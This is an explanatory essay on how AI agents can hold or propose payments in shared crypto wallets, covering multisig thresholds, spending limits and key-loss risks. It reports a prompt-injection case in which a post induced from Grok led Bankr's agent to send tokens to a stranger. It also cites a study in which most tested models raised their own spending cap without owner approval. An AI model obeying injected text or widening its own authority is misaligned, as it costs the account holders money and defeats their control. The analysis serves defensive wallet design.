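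The same question is useful for wallets that aren't designed for agents. MetaMask describes its Embedded Wallets as 2-of-3, but the first share comes from the user's login and the second is on the user's device, so one person can reach the threshold. MetaMask then splits a share again among computers in several regions, with a separate threshold that protects against break-ins and outages and doesn't involve any owner's approval.

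Vultisig, another wallet company, offers both extremes. In its "fast vault", the agent holds one key share and the company's server holds the other. The server signs as soon as it receives a request with the right password, so an agent that knows the password can pay alone. In a "secure vault", the agent only proposes payments, and the user's devices complete the signature. Vultisig describes those devices as belonging to one person. If one were Ana's and the other Ben's, and every signature needed both, the couple would have a both-to-sign mandate that no company could waive.

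## The agent's place among the signers

An agent can hold one of four positions in a shared account. It can be the only signer, one signer among people, one of several agent signers, or a proposer, which drafts payments but has no key that counts towards the threshold. Safe publishes setup guides for the first three. The position determines how many key holders have to sign before money moves.

### An agent that signs alone

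Safe's *Basic setup to equip your AI agent with a Smart Account* explains how to create an account with the agent as its only signer. Safe discourages this 1-of-1 arrangement as "not the most secure", though it adds that many projects choose it for simplicity. If Ana and Ben chose it, the account would accept neither of their signatures, and any rule requiring both to sign would exist only in the agent's instructions.

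Two losses at Bankr in May 2026 show the risk of letting an agent pay without anyone else's approval. Bankr is a trading service whose users tell an AI agent in ordinary language what to buy, sell or send, sometimes in public posts on the social network X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In one of the losses, on 4 May, someone induced Grok to post a text that Bankr's agent took for a payment order, and the agent sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at 150,000 to 200,000 dollars.

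The attacker never touched a private key. Bankr developer 0xDeployer, quoted in CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), said that an earlier version of the agent ignored Grok's posts to stop one language model from passing orders to another, but the team left that block out when it rewrote the agent. 0xDeployer also said that 80% of the funds had been returned.

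Privy, which supplies Bankr's wallets, wrote in *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025) that its servers manage the wallets' keys "on behalf of the user" and that Bankr's agent can carry out transactions from the wallets. Base's developer documentation describes Bankr as storing and managing the keys, while an agent requests transactions without seeing them. According to 0xDeployer, whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and the staff of Bankr and xAI do not. These descriptions are compatible if "control" means the ability to give orders. Company servers stored the key and used it when the X account posted instructions. None of the descriptions mentions a signature from the user's own device. The agent never had the key, but its request was enough to get a signature, so in practice this was a 1-of-1 account.

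The second loss is harder to classify because explanations of it differ. On 19 May, Bankr posted that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, that it had locked the system, and that it would reimburse all lost funds. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reproduces the post and reports individual losses of up to 150,000 dollars, but no confirmed total. Yu Xian, who founded the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the link between Grok and Bankr's agent. Austen Allred, one of the victims, saw no sign that anyone had logged in to his account, which suggested to him that the attacker had obtained the private keys. Bankr said malware on users' own devices was also possible.

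A second signature from a person's phone would have stopped the 4 May payment if somebody had looked at it and refused. Whether it would have helped on 19 May depends on the cause. If the attacker got into the place where Bankr kept its keys, they would have taken a second key stored there too. A key on Ana's phone would have been safe from that attack, but not from malware on the phone. According to Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, Bankr now has default caps of 500 dollars per payment and per day, which reduce the size of a loss but don't require a second person's approval.

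An agent that signs alone can also lose everything without being attacked. The agent Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of one token in a mistaken tip. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values that holding at 441,000 dollars.

### One agent key among people's keys

Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* recommends a threshold of 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 for an agent that works alongside people, with the agent holding one key. A threshold of at least two prevents the agent from paying alone. There should be more signers than the threshold requires, so that the account still works after someone loses a key. Safe warns that collecting the approvals can take minutes or hours.

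The guide's sample code sets up a 2-of-3 account for one agent and two people, which would fit Ana and Ben exactly. The agent creates the account, drafts and signs a payment, and uploads it to the queue, where the human signers can see it. Either of them can then add the second signature needed to pay.

Now Ben asks for the 6,000. The agent drafts the payment and adds its signature, and Ben approves it in his wallet. With two signatures, the account sends the money to his brother. Ana could have seen the draft in the queue, but Ben may need only a few seconds to approve it, and her refusal wouldn't stop the payment. If the agent signs for whoever asks, either holder can spend the money without the other's consent, as in an either-to-sign account.

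The extra click protects the couple from outsiders. Safe points out that nobody can rob the account merely by convincing the agent to make a malicious payment, because a person must approve it too. This improves on Bankr's arrangement. But it doesn't protect Ana from Ben, since he can give that approval himself. He and the agent could even remove her from the list of signers.

Ana and Ben might instruct the agent to sign only after both have agreed in a chat. Ana would then rely on the agent to follow that instruction and to recognise her messages. If Ben can message the agent from her phone, he can fake her agreement. If both holders do agree, they can sign the payment themselves without the agent's key.

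### How many holders have to sign

Simple arithmetic shows which arrangements can protect every holder. Suppose holders have h keys, one each, and agents have g keys. All keys count equally, and the threshold is t.

A payment needs t signatures, and at most g of them can come from agents. The holders have to supply the rest:

holders' signatures ≥ t − g

Nothing better is possible, because if every agent signs, t − g holders are enough. (If t is smaller than g, the agents can pay without any holder.) Suppose the group wants a guarantee that at least k holders approve every payment. They need

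t ≥ k + g

They will probably also want to be able to pay if the agents stop working, or if they no longer trust them. The holders then have to reach the threshold with their own keys, so

t ≤ h

A suitable t exists only if

k + g ≤ h

A both-to-sign or all-to-sign mandate requires every holder's consent, so k equals h and the condition becomes g ≤ 0, which means the agent can't have a key that counts toward the threshold. Ana and Ben can have any two of these three things: a guarantee that they both approve every payment, an account that works without the agent, and a key for the agent that counts.

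| Arrangement | Holders' keys (h) | Agents' keys (g) | Holders who must sign (t − g) | Can the holders pay without an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1, agent only | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2-of-3, one agent | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3-of-5, one agent | 4 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 5-of-7, one agent | 6 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 2-of-4, two agents | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 3-of-3, one agent | 2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 2-of-2, agent only proposes | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

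Each key given to an agent lowers by one the maximum number of people whose approval the group can guarantee. Four friends who give an agent one key can set the threshold at 4-of-5, which ensures that at least three of them approve and still lets the four pay without the agent. They can't also ensure that all four approve. This may be acceptable for a club whose rules call for a majority. For example, if an agent holds one key, Safe's 5-of-7 threshold ensures that at least four of the six people sign. When only two people share the wallet with an agent, the agent can replace the consent of one of them, which is half the group.

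The agent's key also makes Safe's recommendations seem to protect against lost keys better than they do. A 2-of-3 account shared by Ana, Ben and the agent survives the loss of one key, but if Ben loses his, Ana can pay only if the agent also signs. If she distrusts the agent by then, she has no other co-signer.

At 3-of-3, every payment needs Ana, Ben and the agent. That protects Ana from Ben, but it gives the agent a veto. If the agent refuses to sign or its operator loses the key, all 12,000 stays in the account, and the couple can't remove the agent from the list because that takes three signatures too. An outsider could do harm just by deceiving the agent into refusing to sign. A 3-of-3 account also goes against Safe's advice to have more signers than the threshold requires.

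Giving each holder more than one key can avoid this result. If Ana and Ben have two keys each, the agent has one, and the threshold is 4-of-5, Ben and the agent have only three keys between them and still need Ana, while the couple can sign without the agent. But the couple would do better to drop the agent's key and use 3-of-4. Ben still can't sign alone, and because any three keys are enough, the couple can lose one without needing the agent's help.

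A guard could also make an exception by requiring both holders' signatures, whatever the threshold. The agent's signature could then never replace Ana's or Ben's, so there would be little reason to give the agent a key that counts toward the threshold.

### Two agents that check each other

Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup* gives keys to two agents and two people and sets the threshold at 2-of-4. One agent drafts and signs a payment, and the other is supposed to check it, sign it and send it to the network. Safe recommends including the human signers so that the account stays fully functional. Any two signatures meet the threshold, so the two people can make payments on their own, as can the two agents.

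Safe presents the setup as a guarantee that another agent approves whatever one agent proposes. The account doesn't enforce that either, because it accepts any two of the four keys. Ben could approve the first agent's draft before the second agent had looked at it. If the couple raised the threshold to 3, at least one of them would have to sign every payment, but they could no longer pay without an agent. No threshold can both require a signature from the couple and let them pay without an agent, because k + g is 1 + 2 = 3 and h is only 2.

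The value of the second agent depends on a check that developers have to write themselves. In the sample code, the second agent fetches the first payment in the queue and executes it, and a comment marks where it could examine the payment first. If a developer copied the code unchanged, the second agent would sign each payment without reviewing it.

Even with a proper check, two agents may be less independent than two people. If both use the same language model or read the same misleading invoice, they may make the same mistake. The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) also lists collusion between agents among the threats to such systems. The Bankr loss of 4 May involved no shared model and no reported collusion. Grok produced a text and Bankr's agent acted on it, so having two AI systems helped the attacker instead of hindering them.

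A second agent can still catch errors. It might notice that an invoice has a new account number or that the first agent has already paid a bill. It could do this just as well without a key of its own, by sending Ana and Ben a warning.

### Could the agent be a neutral third signer?

A defender of the 2-of-3 account could reply that the agent needn't sign for whoever asks. Like the arbiter in Andresen's escrow example, it could co-sign one holder's payment only when the payment is reasonable. Couples do get into deadlocks, and an agent would be an easy way to resolve them. It is also more practical than asking a friend because it is available at any hour.

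In a two-of-three wallet shared by two holders and an agent, the agent's signature makes a difference only when exactly one holder has signed. If both have signed, the payment already has its two signatures, and if neither has, the agent can't pay alone. Every payment that depends on the agent's key is therefore one that a holder has refused or hasn't yet approved.

The couple may want the agent to settle their disagreements. If Ana agreed to this beforehand, a payment the agent approves with Ben is consistent with the mandate, even if she objects to it. But this is arbitration, and the couple should not think of it as a both-to-sign mandate. The agent must also judge Ben's gift, which a both-to-sign mandate was meant to avoid.

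An arbiter has to be independent of both sides, which is difficult to arrange for an agent that belongs to one household. If the agent runs on Ben's laptop, or Ben can reset the password of the account that hosts it, he may be able to use two of the three keys, his own and the agent's. Safe's sample code passes the agent's private key straight to the signing program, so anyone who can read that program's settings can copy the key. Neither holder alone should have access to the agent's key.

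Ben could also influence the agent without access to its key. If he can edit its instructions, replace the model or delete what Ana told it last week, he can get the decision he wants. The couple would need a rule that both of them must approve such changes, just as both should have to approve a change of signers. Whoever hosts the agent would have to enforce the rule.

The agent would need to hear from Ana as well. Ben can describe the 6,000 as a loan that she already knows about, and an agent that is told only his side has no reason to doubt him. The agent would have to notify Ana, give her time to answer, and distinguish her messages from ones Ben types on her phone. A record that both can read would let Ana see afterwards what the agent had been told and why it signed.

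For the same reason, the agent that pays the household bills is a poor choice of arbiter. Its everyday job is to do what either holder asks, and it would be ruling on drafts it had prepared itself. A separate agent with a separate operator would be better. A company could run one for both holders, but the couple would then be trusting the company with the deciding key, much as they would with a third-key service staffed by people.

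How much of this is worth doing depends on how precisely the couple can state what the arbiter should approve. An ordinary program can apply a rule like "the rent, to this landlord, once a month", and then nobody has to worry about who might influence the agent. If the rule is "anything reasonable", the agent has to use judgment, and all the difficulties above apply.

### An AI that can refuse to sign

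An agent can also review payments that others draft. *Safe Watch Agent* (2025), from the blockchain software developer Gnosis, introduced a fraud-detection agent that joins a Safe as a signer and monitors its queue around the clock. The agent looks for large transfers to unknown or suspicious addresses, excessive network fees, blacklisted recipients, and patterns that suggest fraud or manipulation, then signs or rejects the payment. Gnosis designed it never to start a payment.

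Whether the agent can stop a malicious transaction depends on the threshold. Gnosis writes that the agent "blocks" such a transaction by submitting a rejection. In a Safe, however, cancelling a draft takes as many signatures as making a payment, so the agent can propose the cancellation but can't complete it alone. The agent can always withhold its own signature, but that stops a payment only if too few other signers want the payment to reach the threshold without it.

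Suppose Ana and Ben add this agent as the third signer of a 2-of-3 account. A payment it considers safe then needs only one of them, while a payment it rejects needs both. Ben could pay the electricity bill without Ana, but a suspicious transfer would have to wait for her. However, the agent tests for fraud, and Ben's gift to his brother may not look like fraud. Because the sum is large, the agent might reject it if the brother's address is new. But if Ben has paid his brother several times before and the brother is not on any blacklist, the agent could reasonably approve the 6,000, and Ben could send it without Ana's approval.

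The couple could make the account 3-of-3, so that the agent's refusal would stop even a payment they had both signed. This might protect them from a thief who had fooled them both, but it would also leave them unable to overrule a false alarm. An account that simply counts keys can't both give the agent a veto over the holders and let them pay without it, because, in the terms used earlier, the veto requires t to be greater than h and paying without the agent requires t to be no greater than h.

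The restriction on starting payments is also weaker than it sounds. A Safe has no separate class of keys for reviewers, so the restriction has to be in the agent's own software, and anyone who obtained the agent's key could sign any draft with it. Gnosis has published the code and lets people run their own copy, so Ana can have someone inspect it. But if Ben runs the copy, he may have the key.

Gnosis also offers this check through a demonstration page and a programming interface, and neither requires adding the agent to the account. This suits Ana and Ben better because they can keep a 2-of-2 account, have each draft checked before signing, and decide for themselves what to do about a warning. They shouldn't rely on the check too heavily, since Gnosis' announcement has no figures on how often the agent catches fraud or rejects honest payments.

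### An agent that only proposes

If the agent has no counting key, the mandate no longer depends on its judgement. Ana and Ben list only their own two addresses and set the threshold to 2, so the agent can't supply either approval. The agent reads the bill, fills in the draft and passes it to one of them, whose wallet uploads it with a signature. Once the other has signed too, the agent can submit the payment to the network.

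The Swiss digital-asset banking group Sygnum has tried a version of this with real transactions. The trade publication The Paypers reports that a client gave instructions in plain text, and an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude planned the steps, prepared each transaction, reviewed the blockchain programs involved and flagged possible risks. The client then approved and signed each transaction on their own device, and the private keys never left their control. The agent could handle dollar-token transfers, asset exchanges and lending.

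Sygnum ran the pilot under controlled conditions and doesn't yet offer the agent to clients. The agent would first have to pass regulatory, compliance and security reviews. The pilot shows that an agent can do fairly complicated work without holding a key. It is weaker evidence of how carefully clients would examine the hundredth transaction, or of what happens when two clients who share the wallet disagree.

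A second holder would also increase the work. If the agent's plan has five transactions and each needs Ana's and Ben's signatures, they sign ten times in total. They could reduce that by having the agent combine the steps into one draft, but a combined draft takes longer to read and is easier to misunderstand. The agent also writes both the draft and its explanation, as in Sygnum's pilot, so a holder who reads only the explanation is still relying on the agent.

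Companies that handle payments for institutions use a similar separation. Anchorage Digital, which holds crypto assets for institutions, requires a quorum of approvals for withdrawals and external transfers and tells developers to "never let an agent approve them". In the Stellar network's payout software, an Initiator, which can be a person or a program, can create and save a batch of payments but can't submit it. An Approver can submit the batch but can't create one, and nobody can have both roles. Safe's 2-of-3 sample would break that last rule, because the agent both drafts the transaction and provides one of the two required signatures.

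Stellar's software enforces the roles by checking who is making each request. This works as long as approvals go through that software, whereas a 2-of-2 Safe rejects any payment without Ana's signature, whichever program submits it. A couple who use a company's app instead should check whether "proposer" means that the agent has no key or only that the app hides the approve button from it. Privy, for example, supports wallets in which the user keeps ultimate control but gives the developer permission to sign, so the developer's agent can make payments if it can use that permission.

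Proposer is the only one of the four positions that lets Ana and Ben require both their signatures on every payment and still pay without the agent if they have to. However, the agent can't complete a payment while either of them is unavailable. It can prepare the electricity payment within seconds after the bill arrives, but if Ana is on a long flight, the bill stays unpaid until she lands.

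## Spending limits: payments that skip the joint approval

An electricity bill can usually wait until Ana lands. Many of an agent's smaller purchases can't, because the agent needs what it is buying before it can go on with its task. There may also be a great many of them. Suppose Ana and Ben's agent makes 200 purchases a day, and each holder takes 20 seconds to open, read and sign each one:

200 payments × 2 holders × 20 seconds = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

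That is 67 minutes a day for each of them. At the average of 5.5 cents that Jin and colleagues found on Base, the 200 purchases would cost 11 dollars, so the couple would be better off without the agent. If they rushed and took 5 seconds per signature, they would still spend more than half an hour a day between them and would hardly check anything. Signing one batch each evening would work only for payments that can wait until then. But if the agent makes just six payments a month, joint approval at 20 seconds per signature takes the couple a total of four minutes a month.

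The holders commonly approve a budget instead of each payment. They jointly sign a rule such as "the agent may spend 50 USDC a day", and the agent then pays with its own key until it reaches the limit. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, calls the general idea bounded autonomy. He argues that financial infrastructure for agents is valuable because it widens the range of actions people can safely delegate, and that maximizing agents' freedom is the wrong aim. By delegating a budget, however, Ana and Ben also give up some of their control over each other.

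### Safe's allowance module

In a Safe, the couple can set such a budget with the allowance module, an add-on program that can make payments without the signers' signatures. Safe's guide for agents describes it as a tool for organisations such as DAOs (groups that govern shared crypto funds through published rules and votes), but it works the same way for two people.

According to Safe's *Set up and use spending limits*, an account's signers create the limit. Ana and Ben sign a transaction that instructs the module to register the agent's address as a spender and to set the token, cap and reset interval. If this is the account's first spending limit, the same process also enables the module. The agent can't use the limit until both have signed and someone has submitted the transaction. The spender doesn't have to be a signer, so the agent can have a budget in a 2-of-2 account while still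 only being able to propose larger payments.

The account's threshold sets how many signers must approve a spending limit. In the 2-of-3 account that Safe suggests for an agent and two people, the agent and either person can together grant the agent a budget of any size.

Each cap covers one spender and one token. It can be a one-time sum or reset after an interval. The module measures intervals in minutes, so a day is 1,440, and counts amounts in the token's smallest unit, so 50 USDC is 50,000,000. These units make mistakes easy. The sample code in Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury* sets a limit of 1 USDC a day, but the text below it gives the limit as 10. If someone set a 50 USDC cap to reset every 60 minutes instead of every 1,440, the agent could spend 1,200 USDC a day.

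To pay, the agent signs the token, the recipient, the amount and a nonce that the module keeps for this allowance. The module checks the signature and the remaining allowance, then triggers the payment from the account. If the agent has 30 USDC left and a bill comes to 60, the whole 60 needs both holders' signatures. According to Candide, which makes software for smart accounts, version 1.0.0 of the module also limits a spender to 65,534 transfers of one token from one account. At 200 a day, the agent would reach that limit after about 328 days, and the couple would have to register a new address for it.

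The module doesn't restrict who receives the money. Safe's sample code sends it to the agent's own address, which could be convenient for x402 because the agent can sign for each purchase from there. But the joint account has no control over money that has left it. If the agent draws 50 USDC a day and spends only 10, after 30 days it has 1,200 USDC at an address that it alone controls.

Ending the budget takes as many signatures as creating it. According to Safe, the spender keeps the old limit until the transaction that changes it goes through. In a 2-of-2 account, if Ana wants to cancel the agent's budget and Ben doesn't, the agent can keep spending. Ana can block an ordinary payment by refusing to sign it, but she can't block payments within a budget she has already approved.

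The couple can avoid this by granting a fixed sum that doesn't reset. Instead of allowing 50 USDC a day indefinitely, they could sign a new allowance of 350 USDC every week. Either of them could then end the arrangement by declining to sign the next one, although the agent could still spend whatever was left. If each person takes 20 seconds to sign, 52 approvals a year would take the two of them about 35 minutes in total. But the agent could spend all 350 USDC on the first day of the week.

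### Limits in other wallets

Some wallets cap spending per session. Coinbase has one that people connect to an AI assistant, and its documentation gives example limits of 5 cents per payment and 5 dollars per session, enough for 100 payments of the maximum size. A session cap limits total spending only if something also limits the number of sessions, and Ana and Ben's agent might need two a day. Base recommends that developers who write their own payment software set a lasting cap on total spending across all the programs that pay.

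An expiry date ends a budget that Ana can't cancel alone. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes a scheme in which the account owner chooses a spender, a token, an allowance per period, and a start and end. A program on the blockchain enforces these terms. Coinbase suggests the permissions for agents and for giving family members controlled access to money. With an allowance of 50 USDC a day for 30 days, the agent can draw at most 1,500 USDC before it needs a new permission.

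MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes* describes three kinds of limit: a cap that resets each period, a fixed total, and a stream that grows over time. In its example of a stream, the spender can use 10 USDC at the start and another 0.1 USDC every second, up to a total of 100, which is reached after 15 minutes. A much slower stream could suit a household. At about 2 USDC an hour, the agent would have roughly 50 a day, but a thief who got in early could take only the small amount that had built up by then.

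Circle caps each payment and the total spent per day, week and month. If the user sets no limits, the default is 100 USDC a month. Users can also list the recipients they allow or block. Fireblocks, which supplies wallet systems to companies, recommends a cap per payment, an hourly or daily ceiling, a list of approved destinations and a human approver for large payments.

Coinbase limits recipients differently. An agent connected to its assistant wallet can pay only for x402 services, and only the signed-in person can make transfers to other addresses. This would prevent the agent from sending 6,000 USDC to Ben's brother, but also from paying an electricity company that doesn't accept x402. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes another version, which agents operate by typed commands and can use to send money to other addresses.

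Permissions can also belong to a role, such as "household bookkeeper", so that everyone with the role has the same powers. Gnosis Pay's *About GP Safe* describes a payment account built on Safe, with one module for roles and allowances and another that delays transactions. A delay could give Ana time to notice an unwanted payment, but she would also need the power to cancel it.

| Tool | Caps | Limits on recipients | Can two holders jointly control the limits? |
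|---|---|---|---|
| Safe's allowance module | A single sum or a resetting cap, per token and spender | None in the module | Yes, in a 2-of-2 account |
| Coinbase's assistant wallet | Per payment and per session | The agent can pay only x402 services | No, the wallet has one email login |
| Coinbase's spend permissions | Per period, with a start and end | None in the permission | Not in Coinbase's own smart wallet |
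| Circle's agent wallet | Per payment, day, week and month | Lists of allowed or blocked addresses | No, one emailed code confirms a change |
| MetaMask's scopes | Per period, a stream or a fixed total | Only through additional rules | Depends on who controls the account that grants the permission |
| Fireblocks' policy rules | Per payment and per hour or day | Approved destinations | Yes, if changes require two approvers |

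Coinbase's smart wallet accepts several owners, but Coinbase states that each can act without sign-off from the others, so Ben could grant the agent a permission for all 12,000 by himself. Fireblocks is closer to what the couple need, but its product is for companies with finance and security teams. Of the tools in the table, a 2-of-2 Safe is the simplest way for two private people to control a budget jointly.

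A cap's protection also depends on which computer enforces it. Fireblocks warns that its x402 agent has no spending limit in its own code, and that the agent's optional balance check only confirms that the wallet can cover the seller's price, however high. Fireblocks enforces the limits on its own servers, so they hold even if an attacker takes over the machine that runs the agent. Safe's module and Coinbase's spend permissions enforce theirs on the blockchain.

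### How much can go missing

Suppose a thief obtains the agent's key. Let c be the cap, P the reset period and D the time until somebody discovers the theft and cuts off the budget. The thief takes the full cap at once, and again each time it becomes available, so

loss ≤ c × (floor(D/P) + 1)

where floor means rounding down to a whole number. With a cap of 50 USDC a day and discovery after three days, the couple can lose 50 × (3 + 1) = 200. The extra 1 stands for the first 50, which the thief can take immediately.

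This formula is correct for a rolling limit, which allows at most 50 USDC of payments in any 24 hours. An earlier version of Circle's documentation describes its caps this way. MetaMask's periodic cap instead resets at the start of each period, so a thief can take 50 USDC just before the reset and another 50 just after it. The loss can therefore reach 100 USDC even if Ana discovers the theft within the hour, whereas the formula gives 50. For a periodic cap, D/P must be rounded up instead of down. Both versions of the formula give the same loss at exactly three days, but at two and a half days the rolling limit allows a loss of 150 USDC and the periodic cap allows 200.

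D includes the time Ana needs to get Ben's signature on the cancellation after she notices the theft. If she notices after three days and gets the signature a week later, D is ten days and the loss can reach 550. If Ben is behind the payments and refuses to sign, they can continue for 240 days, until the 12,000 is gone.

When several caps apply, the couple can calculate the maximum loss under each and use the smallest. Circle's earlier documentation gives an example with caps of 500 USDC a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. If a theft lasts ten days, the daily cap allows 5,500 USDC, the weekly cap 4,000 and the monthly cap 5,000, so the thief can take at most 4,000.

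The couple can also use the formula to choose a cap. If they could bear to lose 200 USDC and are sure to check the account every three days, they can allow 50 a day. If they check only once a week, the cap should be 25, because 25 × (7 + 1) is also 200. These caps limit the loss to 200 USDC only if the couple can cancel the budget as soon as they find a problem.

### Losses outside the formula

The formula covers one spender and one token. Safe lets the couple add more spenders and tokens to the same policy, with a separate cap for each combination of spender and token. If two agents can each spend 50 dollars a day in each of two dollar tokens, the possible loss after three days rises from 200 to 800 dollars. OpenZeppelin's *Allowance API Reference* describes a program for the Sui blockchain that lets one spending right cover budgets in several currencies. Whoever presents that right can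 spend from all of them, so the possible loss from a leak is the sum of the budgets.

A cap on each payment does not limit the number of payments. If the agent can pay up to 50 USDC at a time and has no daily cap, it can send Ben's brother 6,000 USDC in 120 payments. A guard that requires both signatures only above 500 USDC has the same weakness, since 12 payments of 500 also make 6,000. Fireblocks' hourly or daily ceiling limits the total, however many payments the agent makes.

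A new limit may not cover older permissions. On Ethereum and similar networks, an account can give another address standing approval to take tokens from it. When the agent grants such an approval, Circle counts the full amount against the cap. But Circle's policies don't cancel existing approvals, and an address that has one can use it without going through Circle's checks. Before relying on a new cap, the couple should check for old approvals and cancel them.

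### Below the cap, either holder can spend

A daily cap protects the couple fairly well against a thief, but less well against each other. If the agent follows either holder's instructions within the 50 USDC cap, either of them can approve those payments alone, as under the either-to-sign mandate.

Ben can no longer send his brother 6,000, half the fund, in one payment. At 50 a day, it would take him 120 days, so Ana would have months to notice instead of seconds. But she can't stop the payments if cancelling the budget requires his signature.

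A more ordinary problem is that one holder can use up the budget. If Ben asks the agent to buy a 50 USDC concert ticket in the morning, nothing is left when Ana asks it to reorder printer ink at noon. Her purchase then needs Ben's signature, although his didn't need hers, so the budget again favours whoever asks first. If the agent tries to prevent this by saving some of the money for Ana, it has to judge how much each of them deserves, which is the sort of decision the couple didn't want it to make.

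Ana agreed to the budget's total, but the couple shouldn't treat that as consent to each thing the agent buys. She knew when she signed that Ben could give the agent orders, and the cap could be seen as the amount she is content to let him decide about. Many couples let each other make small purchases without asking, and an either-to-sign mandate is fine for small sums if both people want one. However, Ana may have signed with groceries and data services in mind, and Safe's allowance module has no setting for the purpose of a payment.

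A list of approved recipients restores some joint control. If changing the list takes both signatures, Ben can't have the agent pay his brother until Ana agrees to add him. But Ben can still spend the whole budget at a shop on the list. The list also slows an agent that is supposed to find new suppliers, because the holders have to approve each one before the agent first buys from it.

### Separate budgets for Ana and Ben

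The couple could split the daily budget into 25 USDC for Ana's requests and 25 for Ben's. In a Safe, they would register two spender addresses and give each its own cap. Ben could then spend his 25 on anything without reducing Ana's.

For this to work, each budget needs its own agent, or at least a key that can be used only for one holder's requests. If a single agent has both keys, the account can't check whose request led to a payment, so the division depends on the agent recognising who is speaking.

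Separate caps also don't set any money aside, or as OpenZeppelin puts it, "Budgets are ceilings, not reservations". If the shared account is down to 30 USDC and each holder has 25 left to spend, whoever spends first can take 25 and leave the other with 5. To reserve the money, the couple have to move it into separate accounts. Fireblocks recommends this for companies, with a separate vault for each agent or for each team's agents. The most an agent can lose is then its vault's balance, and an attacker who takes over one agent can't reach the money in other vaults. Fireblocks also advises keeping the balance small and topping it up on a schedule. Ana and Ben could both sign the top-ups.

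After that, however, the couple no longer share the money in practice. Each has a personal allowance that came from a joint fund. This works well for personal purchases, and they could keep a third account for shared expenses, with a list of recipients such as the phone company and the supermarket. If Ana and Ben get 10 USDC a day each and the household account gets 30, the total is still 50. A thief with all three keys could still take 200 in three days, but one with only the key to Ben's budget could take just 40. The drawbacks are that there are more accounts to look after and Ana's unspent money can't cover Ben's shortfall.

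Separate budgets stop one holder from using up the other's money. But the couple gives up joint control over small sums, so separate budgets suit them only if they didn't much want that control. Separate budgets also don't help with a shared purchase, such as a washing machine, from an unfamiliar seller. A household makes few purchases like that, though, and it is reasonable to spend 40 seconds of two people's time agreeing on one.

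### Who may raise the cap

Raising a cap must require both signatures, just as lowering an account's threshold must, because otherwise Ben could raise the cap alone and then send the 6,000. The same applies to any change that lets the agent spend more, including a shorter reset interval, another spender or token, a new recipient and a later expiry date. Fireblocks recommends two approvers for every policy change so that nobody can widen an agent's authority unnoticed. In Cobo's design, the spending limits are part of an agreement with the agent and stay fixed once the agreement is active. That protects the couple from later changes, but they would still need joint control over who can approve a new agreement.

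Reducing a cap is less dangerous, so it would make sense to let either holder do it alone. Ana could then stop a leak on the day she found it, which would keep D short in the loss formula. Ben could misuse this power during a quarrel by cutting off the household's purchases, but the money would stay in the account and they could restore the budget later. Safe's allowance module requires the same signatures for an increase and a removal, so a couple who wanted this arrangement would need a custom program. Short expiry dates achieve much of the same effect with less work.

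Joint approval also has to come through a channel that the agent can't use. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of the ten AI models tested on a commercial agent wallet raised their own spending cap without the owner's approval in at least one run. Instructing an agent to respect the limit is therefore not enough if the agent is able to change it.

Ana and Ben should each approve changes on a device that the agent doesn't operate, such as their own phones. If both wallets are on the family computer that also runs the agent, requiring two signatures protects them much less than they might expect. The agent also shouldn't have unrestricted access to an account that receives security codes, and Circle tells its users to enter such codes themselves. The agent can draft the change and explain the reason for the increase, but the holders should read the new limit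 on the wallet's own screen. Safe's confirmation page shows the account, the spender and every limit before anyone signs.

The couple rarely need to raise the agent's daily limit for one expensive day. If a repair costs 180 USDC and the limit is 50, both holders can sign that single payment, and the limit stays at 50.

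## Lost keys, absent holders and refusals to sign

Joint approval stops some wrong payments, but it can also block legitimate ones. The two holders of a 2-of-2 account can approve a 180 USDC repair in under a minute if they both have their keys. If Ben loses his phone and has no backup, the account can't pay for the repair or anything else that needs his signature. The same happens if a holder dies or refuses to sign, because the account checks only whether it has enough signatures.

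### The odds with one, two and three keys

Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, calculates how often different combinations of keys fail. He puts each key in one of four states:

| State of the key | Can the owner use it? | Can an attacker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | No |
| Lost | No | No |
| Leaked | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen | No | Yes |

The wallet fails if the owner has too few usable keys to spend the funds, or if an attacker has enough to spend them. Eyal counts it as a failure even when both can spend them, because each could offer the network's operators a higher fee to process their own transaction first, and a thief who gives up nearly the whole sum in fees still makes a profit.

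Suppose that by the time Ana and Ben want to pay, each key has a 2% chance of having been lost, a 1% chance of having leaked, and no chance of having been stolen outright. These percentages are only illustrative. Suppose too that each key is lost or leaked independently of the others, and that the couple always agree, so they count as a single owner.

With one key, the chance of failure is 2% + 1% = 3%. A 2-of-2 wallet locks the couple out if either key is lost:

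1 − 0.98² = 3.96%

If a couple shares a 2-of-2 wallet, a thief needs both keys. Assuming each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen, theft adds only 0.01² = 0.01% to the risk of losing the funds. With 1-of-2, a thief needs just one key, but the couple is locked out only if both keys are lost. With 2-of-3, a thief needs two keys, and the couple is locked out only if two are lost.

| Rule | Owners can't pay | A thief can pay | Total failure |
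|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 2.00% | 1.00% | 3.00% |
| 2-of-2 | 3.96% | 0.01% | 3.97% |
| 1-of-2 | 0.04% | 1.99% | 2.03% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.15% |

A 2-of-2 wallet, which needs both keys and has no spare, is the worst of the four, and nearly all of its failures are lockouts. On 12,000 USDC, the average loss would be about 476 USDC with 2-of-2 and 18 USDC with 2-of-3. If keys were twice as likely to leak as to be lost, 2-of-2 and 1-of-2 would swap places in the ranking, but 2-of-3 would still have the lowest total.

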